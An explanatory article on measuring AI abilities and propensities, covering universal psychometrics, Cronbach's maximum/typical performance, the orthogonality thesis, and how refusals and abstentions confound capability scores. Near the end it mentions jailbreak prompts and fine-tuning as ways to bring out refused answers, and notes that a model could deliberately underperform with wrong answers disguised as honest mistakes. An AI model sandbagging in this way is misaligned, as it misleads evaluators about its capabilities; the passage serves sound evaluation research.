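# Abilities and behavioural tendencies in AI systems: universal psychometrics, the capability–propensity distinction and the orthogonality thesis

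## What do ability, trait, capability and propensity mean?

Psychologists separate what a person can do from what the person usually does, and they write different kinds of tests for the two. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, and philosophers distinguish how intelligent an agent is from which goals it pursues. Universal psychometrics is a research programme that tries to measure minds and machines of all kinds by common methods. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in the *Preface* to *The Measure of All Minds*, describes its subject as the behavioural features of any interactive system, which for him includes people, animals, robots, chatbots and swarms. A behavioural feature is any measurable, reasonably lasting property of how a system behaves, such as skill at arithmetic or shyness.

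In a hypothetical example, two chess programs, A and B, each play 1,000 games against the same opponents and win 600. Program A plays a gambit in 700 of its games, giving up a pawn or a piece early on for a faster attack. Program B does this in 20 games. The programs are equal in ability, as measured by win rate, but differ widely in style, as measured by the share of games with a gambit. A higher win rate means better chess, whereas a higher share of gambits is neither better nor worse, since both programs win equally often.

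### Items, difficulty and latent constructs

An item is one question or task instance in a test. For the chess programs, an item could be a game against a particular opponent or a position in which they must find the winning move. An item's difficulty is how much it demands of the test-taker, so a game against a grandmaster is more difficult than a game against a beginner.

Testers can measure an item's difficulty in two ways. The older way is to give the item to many test takers and count it as hard if most of them fail. This is the usual practice in item response theory, a family of models that estimate the probability of success on an item from a property of the subject and properties of the item. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer way, in which a language model reads each item and grades its demands against a written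 scale. The grade then does not depend on who else took the test.

Difficulty matters because a raw score depends on the mix of items. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system π on a set of problems M as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here R(π, μ) is the system's result on a single problem μ, E denotes the expected value of that result, and p(μ) is the probability that the test draws that problem. Suppose a program solves 90 per cent of easy puzzles and 20 per cent of hard ones. It should score 76 per cent on a test with 80 easy puzzles and 20 hard ones, but 55 per cent on a test with 50 of each, because p has changed. Similarly, winning 60 per cent of chess games against schoolchildren is a different achievement from winning 60 per cent against grandmasters. Elo ratings, the standard chess ratings, take the strength of the opponents into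 account, though Hernández-Orallo notes that results from matches are always relative to the other participants.

Researchers can't read a program's chess ability directly from a results table. They have to infer it from many responses, and a property that they can only infer in this way is called a latent construct. A test score is evidence of the construct, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever.

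Luck is the simplest reason the evidence can mislead. Over 1,000 games, chance alone could easily move the win rate three percentage points up or down. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), a review of psychological tests for the United States disability system, explains that psychologists treat every score as a true score plus an error. They often report a range that probably contains the true score.

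Playing more games reduces the error from luck, but this doesn't help if the test measures the wrong property. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, raised this worry about a test of "interpretation of data", which might measure how well people read instead. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) complain that AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems developers use to compare models, often fail to distinguish a system that understands a task from one that has memorised the answers. For this reason, the Institute of Medicine applies the word "valid" to interpretations of scores, never to tests themselves. A program's score on a collection of chess puzzles may support the conclusion that it is good at tactics without supporting the conclusion that it is intelligent.

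A low score can also mean that a system has a capability but failed to show it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A chess program that loses every game on time because its computer is too slow may still have plenty of competence, but its results would not show it.

The same applies to the share of gambits. If program B's opponents happened to choose openings that leave no room for a gambit, its 2 per cent reflects their choices rather than its style. Style is also a latent construct, so an evaluator needs to observe a fair range of situations before inferring it.

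### Ability and trait in human psychometrics

A cognitive ability is a property that lets a system perform well over a range of information-processing tasks. Memory and spatial reasoning are examples in people. The definition requires a range of tasks because a system could solve one puzzle by luck or by recalling the answer, but success across many unfamiliar puzzles of the same kind is hard to explain without an ability. Universal psychometrics has a stricter, formal definition.

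A personality trait is a lasting pattern in how a system typically behaves, such as caution or sociability, with no level that is best for every task. For example, great caution helps someone who packs parachutes but would hinder an auctioneer. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describe personality as a characteristic set of patterns in thinking, feeling and striving that shape how an agent adjusts to its surroundings. They adopt the "Big Five" model, which psychologists use widely and have replicated across cultures. Its traits are openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

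An item on an ability test almost always has a correct answer, but an item on a personality questionnaire rarely does, even though employers sometimes prefer one answer to another. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of asking people whether they would rather go ice skating or to a movie.

Lee Cronbach, the first author of the 1955 paper, had already classified tests by this contrast in 1949, and he restated the classification in 1960. Tests of maximum performance measure how well people do when asked to do their best. Tests of typical performance measure "not what the person can do but what he does", as quoted in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008). His example was an employee's courtesy, which matters on ordinary days when she is not on her best behaviour.

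Klehe and Latham also checked whether the two kinds of test differ in practice. They studied 167 business students at a Canadian university, whose classmates rated their teamwork in general and during a five-day period of maximum performance. They compared these ratings with tests of knowledge and skill and with interviews about past choices and future intentions, which they treated as measures of motivation. The ability tests and the motivation interviews loaded on different factors, meaning that each set formed its own statistical group. Ability alone predicted maximum performance, while ability and motivation together predicted typical performance.

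The two factors still had a correlation of 0.44, so more able students also tended to be more motivated. The study covered one course at one university, and only 79 of the students gave interviews, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the correlation suggests that two properties can be distinct without being independent. Typical behaviour also depends partly on what a person can do, so it doesn't measure motivation alone.

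### Capability and propensity in AI evaluation

AI evaluators use a different pair of words, capability and propensity. A capability is what a system can do when it has suitable prompts, tools and motivation, and a propensity is what it tends to do in a stated range of situations. Romero and colleagues define them informally as what the subject can do and what it tends to do, which is very close to Cronbach's version.

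Grey and Segerie describe a hypothetical system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. A coding test would reveal the skill but not the restraint. Someone who watched the system in ordinary use for months would see that it doesn't write such code unprompted, but might never learn that it can. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. This bias makes its assignments worse than they need to be. More planning skill would not help, because the system already finds the best assignment when gender and age play no part.

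The difference affects how evaluators run their tests. To measure a dangerous capability, they want an upper bound on what the system could do, so they try to elicit its best performance with better prompts, added tools or further training. To measure a propensity, they usually want to see how the system behaves by default. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in their textbook chapter *Evaluations* that propensity evaluations measure behavioural tendencies "rather than just maximum abilities", wording that is close to Cronbach's. However, the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, defines model elicitation as work to enhance a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, so that evaluators can measure the full range of both.

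The simplest measure of a propensity is a proportion, like the share of gambits. PropensityBench, a test from the AI evaluation company Scale AI, lets a model choose between acceptable and harmful actions. The propensity score is the proportion of scenarios in which the model picks the harmful action. Scale AI reports separate scores for scenarios with no pressure on the model and scenarios with maximum pressure. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which situations it covers, so the definition of propensity has to mention a stated range of situations.

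Evaluators want to measure both capability and propensity because neither alone is enough to estimate a risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of shared research aims, says that to judge how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, evaluators must also assess the system's propensity to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that propensities will matter more as models improve, because a lack of skill will less often prevent dangerous behaviour. The 2025 Singapore document called the science of evaluating both properties "nascent", and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still calls it "not fully mature".

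"Propensity" covers more than dangerous tendencies and personality traits. It also includes what a psychologist would call values or motives. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a model's tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as if they were facts) as an example of a propensity under the EU code. The battery that Romero and colleagues released lists 28 propensities, only five of which are the Big Five traits. The others include risk aversion, the need for power, altruism, respect for tradition and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also count biases, stylistic preferences and "value alignment" as propensities.

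### Intelligence and final goals

The third division comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

A third hypothetical chess program, C, searches positions as deeply as A and B do, but its programmers have set it to lose by checkmate as quickly as possible. It wins no games, so by win rate it is the worst player. Yet forcing an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate can take a lot of calculation, and C may be as good at calculating as A. C also loses as regularly as A plays gambits, so an evaluator could record losing as a propensity and give it a percentage. It is much less clear that this percentage describes the same sort of thing as A's share of gambits, because A plays gambits in order to win, while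 losing is C's whole aim.

Ability and trait, capability and propensity, and intelligence and final goal may be three names for one distinction, or three different distinctions. The first term in each pair seems to mean roughly the power to succeed at tasks. The second terms seem less alike. A trait is a typical manner of behaving, a propensity is any tendency within some range of situations, and a final goal might not show in behaviour until an agent gets the chance to act on it. If the three pairs express one distinction, a good method for measuring one pair should work for the others, and evidence that abilities and traits vary separately would also be evidence about intelligence and goals. Otherwise, each distinction needs its own evidence.

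## How does universal psychometrics separate abilities from personality?

Universal psychometrics at first covered only abilities. In *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (2012), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda presented it as the measurement of cognitive abilities in any individual or group, whether biological, artificial or a mixture. Their journal article *Universal psychometrics* (2014) kept the same scope. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo widened the subject to behavioural features in general, including personality. As a result, the programme has a detailed formal account of ability but a much thinner account of personality.

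Universal psychometrics studies what its founders call the machine kingdom. *Extended Nature*, the first chapter of Hernández-Orallo (2017), describes it as the set of all computable interactive systems. An interactive system receives observations and responds with actions, and it is computable if a computer could in principle reproduce its behaviour. People and animals belong too, assuming that a brain does nothing a computer couldn't do with enough time and memory.

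### Why human tests do not carry over to machines

Human intelligence tests may not be a good way to compare such different systems. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed giving IQ tests to Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. In reply, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) pointed out that a program by Sanghi and Dowe had already taken such tests in 2003. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

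The program could handle only a few kinds of question. For a series such as 3, 6, 12, 24, it checked whether each number came from adding a fixed amount to the previous one, multiplying the previous one by a fixed amount, or following some other standard pattern, such as the square numbers. For questions about which prefix or suffix completes several words, it searched its word list. It had no method for picture puzzles or odd-one-out questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn on them.

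Hernández-Orallo reports that the program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests. Test designers scale IQ so that adults average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so the program was about a quarter of a standard deviation below the human mean. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests named after the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others. Sanghi and Dowe were clear that the program was not intelligent.

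The same tests work reasonably well on people because someone who is good at completing series is usually good at many other mental tasks too, so a short test supports a prediction about the rest. Psychologists found these correlations by testing humans, and the correlations don't hold for the program, which could do almost nothing else. Hernández-Orallo also gives the example of reaction time, which correlates with intelligence in people. There is no good reason to expect a machine that responds faster to be more intelligent.

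Detterman's side could have replied by choosing IQ tests that the program fails. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agree that this would be easy, but they compare such tests to a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA separates humans from current machines without measuring intelligence, and designers must replace it whenever machines learn to solve it.

Their argument is about intelligence tests, but it should apply to other human tests too. Personality questionnaires also rely on studies that link people's answers to their behaviour, so interpreting a language model's answers requires separate evidence. A human test might turn out to measure the same property in people and machines, but researchers have to check whether it does.

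Checking is harder with machines than with a new group of people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that machines have no normative population, a standard group whose average could serve as a reference point. Programmers can write a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. If they filled the sample with copies of it, the easy items would appear to be the hard ones.

### One task, many interfaces

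To compare a person with a program or an ape, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, hold the task constant and change only the interface. The interface carries the task's signals to the subject and the subject's actions back to the task. In universal psychometrics, a cognitive task is an interactive system with a score function that turns what the subject does into a result.

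Suppose the task is to tell which of two quantities is smaller. An ape could do it by touching one of two groups of dots on a screen, and a program could do the same task with the dots presented as an array of ones and zeros. But if the tester gave the program the numerals 5 and 7 instead, the interface would remove the need to count, making the program's test easier than the ape's.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore require that a fair interface neither add information about the task nor hide any. One way to guarantee this is a one-to-one mapping, so that each signal from the task corresponds to exactly one signal to the subject. They note that the mapping needs further limits, because the translation can itself take a lot of computation.

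Keeping the interface constant as well would be unfair in a different way, because people do much better on the same exercise when they see it as a picture than as a string of characters. Timing matters too. The chimpanzee Ayumu can locate the numbers 1 to 9 on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one. A tester who showed everyone the numbers for 60 milliseconds to compare their memory might be measuring speed of perception instead.

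The solution that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose is to search for the conditions in which each subject does best. They define the result of a universal test as

U(π, M, Θ) = max<sub>θ∈Θ</sub> lim<sub>τ→∞</sub> Υ(π, M, θ, τ)

Here π is the subject, M is a class of tasks, and θ is one configuration of timing and resolution from the set Θ. Υ is the score on an ordinary test that lasts for a time τ. The formula gives the highest score that the subject would reach in any configuration, given unlimited time. Real testers can try only some configurations, so they will usually underestimate the subject. They can also overestimate it, because a very long search may train the subject by accident.

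Taking the maximum score across configurations makes sense for an ability, since a system that succeeds in one fair configuration has shown that it can do the task. It makes much less sense for a personality trait. If a man talks constantly at parties and never in meetings, his behaviour at parties overstates how talkative he usually is. To measure his usual behaviour, the tester has to decide which situations count and how much weight to give each one. So this part of the method, at least, can't be applied unchanged to personality.

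An early trial also showed that giving people and machines the same task doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Researchers gave the same exercises, through different interfaces, to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards. Hernández-Orallo says the results were consistent within each group but made less sense when combined, because they didn't show the real difference between people and Q-learning. The test was a prototype with only simple patterns and no social behaviour. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that it may well have been universal but didn't measure intelligence properly.

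### Difficulty without a population

If machines have no normative population, testers can't judge an item's difficulty by how many machines fail it. Universal psychometrics instead tries to calculate difficulty from the item itself. It borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "ab" contain much less information than a million random letters, because a short program can print the repetitions, but a program that prints the random letters has to include nearly the whole list.

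This length is called Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute it for every object, so researchers use approximations such as Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length. The value also depends on the programming language, but the values for any two languages differ by at most a constant.

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used a variant of Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, in which people continue series of letters. Each series has a complexity k, which is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The series a, d, g, j has k = 9, and the answer is m, because each letter is three places after the last. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has k = 12, and the answer is g, because two series alternate, one going backwards one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and the other going forwards two at a time (a, c, e). The series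 c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has k = 14, and the answer is d.

The C-test used values of k from 7 to 14 because its designers found lower values trivial and higher values very hard. When people took the test, their success correlated with k, and their scores correlated strongly with their IQ test results. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the procedure as amateur, so the size of the correlation is not very reliable. Still, the result suggests that a difficulty calculated without human data can match what humans find difficult.

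But the small program that passed IQ tests also scored slightly better than humans on the C-test, and even solved some series with high k. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say this undermined the C-test as a test of general intelligence for machines, though not the mathematical link between series and inductive inference, the skill of finding a rule from examples. A tester can know exactly how hard an item is without knowing how many other things the solver can do.

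Letter series are also a very specialised kind of task. To cover other tasks, Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, moves from single answers to policies, which are ways of acting that give an acceptable result across a whole task. For example, "find the step between letters and repeat it" is a policy that works for many series, whereas the answer "m" solves only one. He defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy. With a base-2 logarithm, each extra unit of difficulty doubles the number of search steps.

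### From success curves to abilities

Once the items have difficulties, a tester can plot how often a system succeeds at each level. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, calls the result an agent characteristic curve. He first counts an item as accomplished (A = 1) if the system's expected result reaches a threshold, such as being right at least 70 per cent of the time. This excludes lucky guesses, since someone who guesses on a question with four options is right only 25 per cent of the time. The curve then gives the share of accomplished items at each difficulty h:

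ψ(h) = P(A = 1 | difficulty = h)

The area under this curve summarises how far the system gets:

ψ = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ψ(h) dh

Hernández-Orallo calls this area the system's capability, which is a narrower use of the word than in AI evaluation. Suppose system D can do every item up to difficulty 10 and none above it, while system E can do half the items at every difficulty up to 20. The area under each curve is 10, so the two are equally capable on this measure. But D is much easier to predict, because anyone who knows an item's difficulty knows whether D will succeed. To predict E's result, they would also need to know whether the item is in the half that E can do.

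He measures this difference with a quantity called spread:

z = √(2m − ψ²), where m = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> h · ψ(h) dh

D has a spread of 0 and E has a spread of 10. Generality is the reciprocal of the spread, 1/z, so it is infinite for D and 0.1 for E. The IQ-test program resembles E because it solved some hard series but had no method for many easy questions of other kinds.

A curve for a single task is of little use for predicting performance on other tasks. In *The Arrangement of Abilities*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) argues that a list of results on particular tasks would be "mostly useless" for predicting what a system does in a new situation. Testers therefore need to group tasks. Psychologists group tasks whose scores rise and fall together in a human population. Hernández-Orallo instead compares the tasks' acceptable policies, so two tasks are similar if turning a good policy for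 one into a good policy for the other takes little extra information. In this sense, adding three-digit numbers is close to adding two-digit numbers and far from recognising faces.

He can then define a cognitive ability as a property over a class of cognitive tasks. Merging two classes gives a more general ability, and the most general, general intelligence, covers every possible cognitive task. Narrow skills and broad abilities therefore differ only in degree.

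Hernández-Orallo adds that an ability is necessary for its tasks but may not be sufficient. Driving a car requires spatial ability, for instance, but a driver also has to know the rules and pay attention. So good driving is evidence of spatial ability, but bad driving might have another cause.

An ability that is necessary for people to do a task may not be necessary for a machine, though. People seem to need a fairly general reasoning ability to do well on IQ tests, but Sanghi and Dowe's program did well without one. It used what Hernández-Orallo calls the big-switch approach, identifying the type of question and then running a routine written for that type. A wide range of tasks makes this approach more work, because every further type of question needs another routine. But a programmer who knows all the types in advance can still use it, so Hernández-Orallo recommends keeping the tasks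 secret until the test.

### How personality enters

*The Measure of All Minds* treats abilities and personality traits as two kinds of behavioural feature. In its first chapter, Hernández-Orallo asks of the systems in the machine kingdom "how do they usually react and what are they able to do?" In a later chapter, *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), he writes that abilities describe what a subject is able to do. He includes personality traits but leaves out emotional states, because a behavioural feature should describe how a subject behaves in general. For example, a chess player's habitual caution would count, but her bad mood after a defeat wouldn't.

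Stability therefore separates abilities and traits from passing states, but not from each other. To distinguish abilities from traits, Hernández-Orallo contrasts, in ordinary words, what a system is able to do with how it usually reacts, which is very close to Cronbach's contrast between maximum and typical performance. Neither passage contains a formal criterion for deciding whether a feature is an ability or a trait. His account of universal psychometrics in *AI Evaluation* covers subjects, tasks, interfaces, difficulty and abilities, but has no corresponding definition of a trait. In the book's preface, he lists how to measure artificial personalities among the new questions that the machine kingdom raises.

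In the chapter on development, he asks whether some cognitive abilities can lead to other abilities and traits, so his division between abilities and traits allows for one to affect the other.

The formal account of ability suggests a criterion, though Hernández-Orallo doesn't state it himself. A stable feature is an ability if having more of it lets a system succeed at harder tasks, within some range of tasks whose difficulties don't depend on who takes them. It is a trait if having more of it helps in some tasks and hurts in others, without letting the system succeed at harder tasks in general. Memory would be an ability under this criterion. Caution would be a trait because the right amount depends on the task, an idea that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turned into a mathematical model in 2026.

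### Is the division only a choice of scoring?

Someone could object that a tester can turn any tendency into an ability by scoring it. A cognitive task is any interactive system with a score function, and this definition doesn't limit what earns points. The chess programs A and B won equally often, but if the tester gives one point for each gambit and ignores who wins, A scores 700 out of 1,000 and B scores 20. A then seems to have far more "gambit ability". Similarly, a psychologist could award a point for every stranger someone greets at a party, which would make extraversion something to be good at.

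A defender of the division can reply that abilities, unlike traits, have a scale of difficulty. Winning at chess gets harder as the opponents improve, so A's win rate should fall. Playing a gambit barely gets harder, because the simplest acceptable policy is to offer the pawn whenever the opening allows it, and this works as well against a grandmaster as against a beginner. B plays chess as well as A, so its low score can't be due to the difficulty of offering a pawn.

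The reply seems right as far as it goes. Giving points for gambits creates a new task, and the ability it calls for is the ability to play gambits, which both programs have. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about thresholds in *I.G*, where he notes that changing the pass mark for a task is like having another task. A shy actor could likewise greet every stranger at the party if there were points for it, and then spend the rest of the week avoiding people. His score would show that he can behave like an extravert and would leave open how he usually behaves. (This assumes that he wants the points, and whether a test-taker is trying is a separate problem.)

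However, the reply depends on how the tester defines difficulty. Psychologists also fit item response models to personality questionnaires, where an item counts as more "difficult" if fewer people agree with it. "I would happily give a speech to a thousand strangers" might be more difficult than "I like meeting people". By this definition, traits have a scale of difficulty too, and the reply fails. It works only if difficulty means how much computation it takes to find a good policy, because agreeing to give the speech takes no more computation than agreeing to meet people.

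Difficulty of that kind can be calculated for letter series, but it's much harder to calculate for the tasks most people care about. To calculate the difficulty of negotiating a contract, a tester would have to define an acceptable result and then search an enormous space of possible policies. The tester would probably fall back on human failure rates or someone's judgement of how demanding the task is. The distinction would then be clear in theory but rest on rougher estimates in practice.

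Many real behaviours also mix a tendency with an ability. A cautious driver slows down for dangers, but she has to notice them first, which is harder in heavy rain. A test of caution with well-hidden dangers would therefore have a scale of difficulty, even though caution is supposed to be a trait. The tester could avoid this by pointing out every danger in advance. If one driver then slows down and another doesn't, the difference is not due to how well they notice dangers.

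So the choice of scoring doesn't create the division between abilities and personality, but the division is clearer between two questions about the same behaviour than between two lists of features. For example, "Can B play a gambit?" and "How often does B play one?" have different answers.

Program C, which plays to lose, is a harder case. It does very well if the tester gives points for losing quickly, and this test has real levels of difficulty because losing on purpose also takes calculation. If the tester gives points for winning, C gets none at any level of difficulty, though its skill at calculation is the same. A tester who had seen only its ordinary games would conclude that it can't play chess, and calculating the difficulty of every position would not correct the mistake.

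## Can an ability be measured when the system may not be trying?

Every ability test relies on an assumption about what the test-taker wants. A school exam relies on pupils wanting marks, and a chess tournament relies on players wanting to win. The second assumption is false for program C, which plays to lose.

A tester can ask people for their best effort, and Cronbach's tests of maximum performance rely on this. Animals don't follow such instructions, so researchers use rewards. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes a chimpanzee with three buttons. A ball appears in one of three cells, and the chimpanzee gets a banana if it presses the matching button. If it presses at random, it gets a banana about a third of the time.

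If the chimpanzee has already eaten twenty bananas and doesn't want another, it may press at random even though it has worked out the rule. It will then score about the same as a chimpanzee that never noticed the ball. The rewards also have to teach the animal what the task is. A low score could therefore mean that the animal can't do the task, hasn't yet learned what the task is, or is full.

### Rewards in the definition of intelligence

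Universal tests use rewards for the same reason, since a tester can't assume that every machine understands instructions. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) include rewards in their definition of intelligence, which is informally an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent could have only one goal. Instead, they add a reward signal, a number that shows how good the agent's current situation is, and define the agent's goal as collecting as much reward as possible.

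Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ could be a game or a maze, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so an environment with K = 10 counts eight times as much as one with K = 13. The sum Υ is high if the agent collects a lot of reward in most simple environments and in many complex ones. Since nobody can compute K in every case, Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition rather than a practical test.

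One of their environments has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates gets all the available reward, and an agent that acts at random gets about half. An agent that understands the rule perfectly but only cares about pressing "up" gets nothing. If it is just as indifferent to reward in other environments, its universal intelligence will be low, however well it understands them.

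Legg and Hutter anticipate part of this problem. They grant that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. This seems reasonable for an agent that has no goal, but less convincing for one that has a goal other than the reward. Anyone who knew Program C's goal could observe how skilfully C pursues it. Yet the formula gives C credit only where losing earns the reward, while an equally skilful agent that pursued reward would also do well where winning earns it.

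A system that works against the reward may reveal its skill by failing too consistently. If the chimpanzee ignores the ball, its chance of pressing twenty wrong buttons in a row is (2/3)<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 3,300. A tester who saw this should suspect that the chimpanzee knows where the ball is and is avoiding the matching button. An indifferent chimpanzee leaves no such clue, because its results look like those of an animal that doesn't understand.

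### When the tester doesn't know what the subject wants

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that a subject is much harder to test properly when the tester doesn't know what it finds rewarding, though it may still react to things. If the tester does know, the test can start with very easy tasks. The subject will probably do something right by chance, get its reward and begin to concentrate on the task. When the rewards are unknown, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest first working out the subject's goals by observing its habits and its resistance to change, much as ethologists do with animals. The ability test could then go ahead as usual.

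The tester would therefore have to learn something about the subject's tendencies before measuring its abilities. But inferring goals from behaviour also requires assumptions about ability. Judging by results alone, C could be a terrible player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. The individual moves would help to distinguish the two, because a terrible player should occasionally play a winning move by chance, whereas C would avoid every winning move it found.

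### Attempts and successes

Language models don't get full of bananas, but they also leave tasks unattempted. Developers have trained the models of 2025 and 2026 to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making weapons. Models also sometimes abstain, replying that they don't know the answer. If a tester gives no marks for refusals and abstentions, the score combines two quantities:

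p = t × s

Here p is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, t is the share that it attempts, and s is the share of its attempts that are correct. Suppose models F and G each take a 1,000-question test and get 300 right. F attempts every question, so t = 1 and s = 0.30. G attempts only 300 questions but gets them all right, so t = 0.30 and s = 1. Both have p = 0.30, as would a model that attempted 600 questions and got half of them right.

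A longer test of the same kind would estimate p more precisely but would not show which pair of t and s produced it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a similar problem in its statistical model, which predicts an AI agent's success from the margin between the agent's capabilities and a task's demands. If each agent also had its own intercept, a constant that raises or lowers its chance of success on every task, a strong agent with a low intercept could produce the same results as a weaker agent with a high one. In synthetic experiments, the correlation between true and estimated overall capability rose from 0.12 to 0.98 when the agents shared an intercept. An agent's relative strengths and weaknesses were recoverable even with separate intercepts.

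A shared intercept is reasonable if the agents are alike in whatever it represents. But if one agent refused tasks far more often than the others, the shared intercept would not capture that difference, and the refusals would lower the agent's estimated capability.

Another approach is to allow for skilled test-takers sometimes failing. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators need an explicit theory of capability, describes cognitive diagnostic models that take this approach. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills still has some probability of getting it wrong, and someone without them has some probability of guessing correctly. A refusal could be treated as a failure by someone with the skills. However, in these models the probability of such a failure depends on the question and is the same for everyone who has the skills.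 If G refuses much more often than other AI systems, an analyst using this method will probably conclude that G lacks the skills.

### Separating unwillingness from inability

The simplest remedy is to record refusals instead of marking them as wrong answers. The tester then knows that G declined 700 questions, but not how many of those it would have got right. The share of the test that G can answer could be anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent.

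Knowing why G declined can narrow this range. If it refused because the questions were about dangerous chemistry, it may know most of the answers, but if it abstained because it was unsure, it would probably get many of them wrong. If it declined exactly the questions it would get wrong, forcing it to answer would leave its score at 30 per cent.

Abstention can also depend on the marking scheme. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer costs a point, answering pays on average only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. A model that took the scheme into account would answer a question with a 40 per cent chance of success under the first scheme and skip it under the second, though it knows the same amount in both cases. (Researchers also measure a model's readiness to answer beyond its knowledge as a propensity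 in its own right.)

A tester can therefore change the incentives and repeat the test. If G's score on the same questions rises from 0.30 to 0.80, G must be able to answer at least 80 per cent of them, because t can't be greater than 1. If the score doesn't change, G may lack the ability, or the new incentive may have no effect on it, just as a chimpanzee that is already full may not work for another banana.

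Varying the difficulty helps too. Suppose the test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and the two models get these shares right:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| G | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

F's results fall as the questions get harder, as expected of a model with limited skill. Limited skill does not easily explain G's results, because a model that can solve 30 per cent of the hard questions should be able to solve most of the easy ones. Similarly, System E, which solved half the items at every difficulty up to 20, might have had patchy skills or might have tried only half the time.

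This method works badly if willingness also depends on difficulty. People often give up on hard questions, and a model may refuse hard questions more often if the hardest are also the most dangerous. G's results would then fall in the same way as F's.

The tester could also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of examples. Suppose fifty examples of answering instead of refusing raise G's score to 90 per cent, including on topics the examples don't cover. G almost certainly had the knowledge already, because fifty examples couldn't have taught it so much. If the tester used 50,000 worked solutions instead, G might have learned the subject from them.

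Evaluators use prompts, tools, training or incentives to bring out a system's best performance, a process they call elicitation. They may show a model some solved problems, ask it to reason step by step, or write "jailbreak" prompts that get it to answer questions it would normally refuse. If a model multiplies well only with a calculator, the ability belongs to the model and the calculator together. A model could also underperform deliberately by giving wrong answers that look like honest mistakes, which a tester couldn't detect by counting refusals.

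### What counts as trying?

In the equation p = t × s, ability is success when the system tries. Philosophers have debated a similar idea, the conditional analysis of ability, since the early twentieth century. On this analysis, a person who would succeed at something if she tried is able to do it. A pianist who refuses to play at a party can still play the piano, because she would play well if she tried.

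The conditional analysis has well-known difficulties. A golfer may try to hole a short putt and miss, even though she is able to hole it, which suggests that the condition should require reliable success over many attempts. A man with a severe fear of spiders would succeed in picking one up if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try. The analysis implies that he can pick up the spider, which sounds wrong to many people. For a model that always refuses to explain how to make a poison, the answer that it can is more useful, because someone might find a way to remove the refusal.

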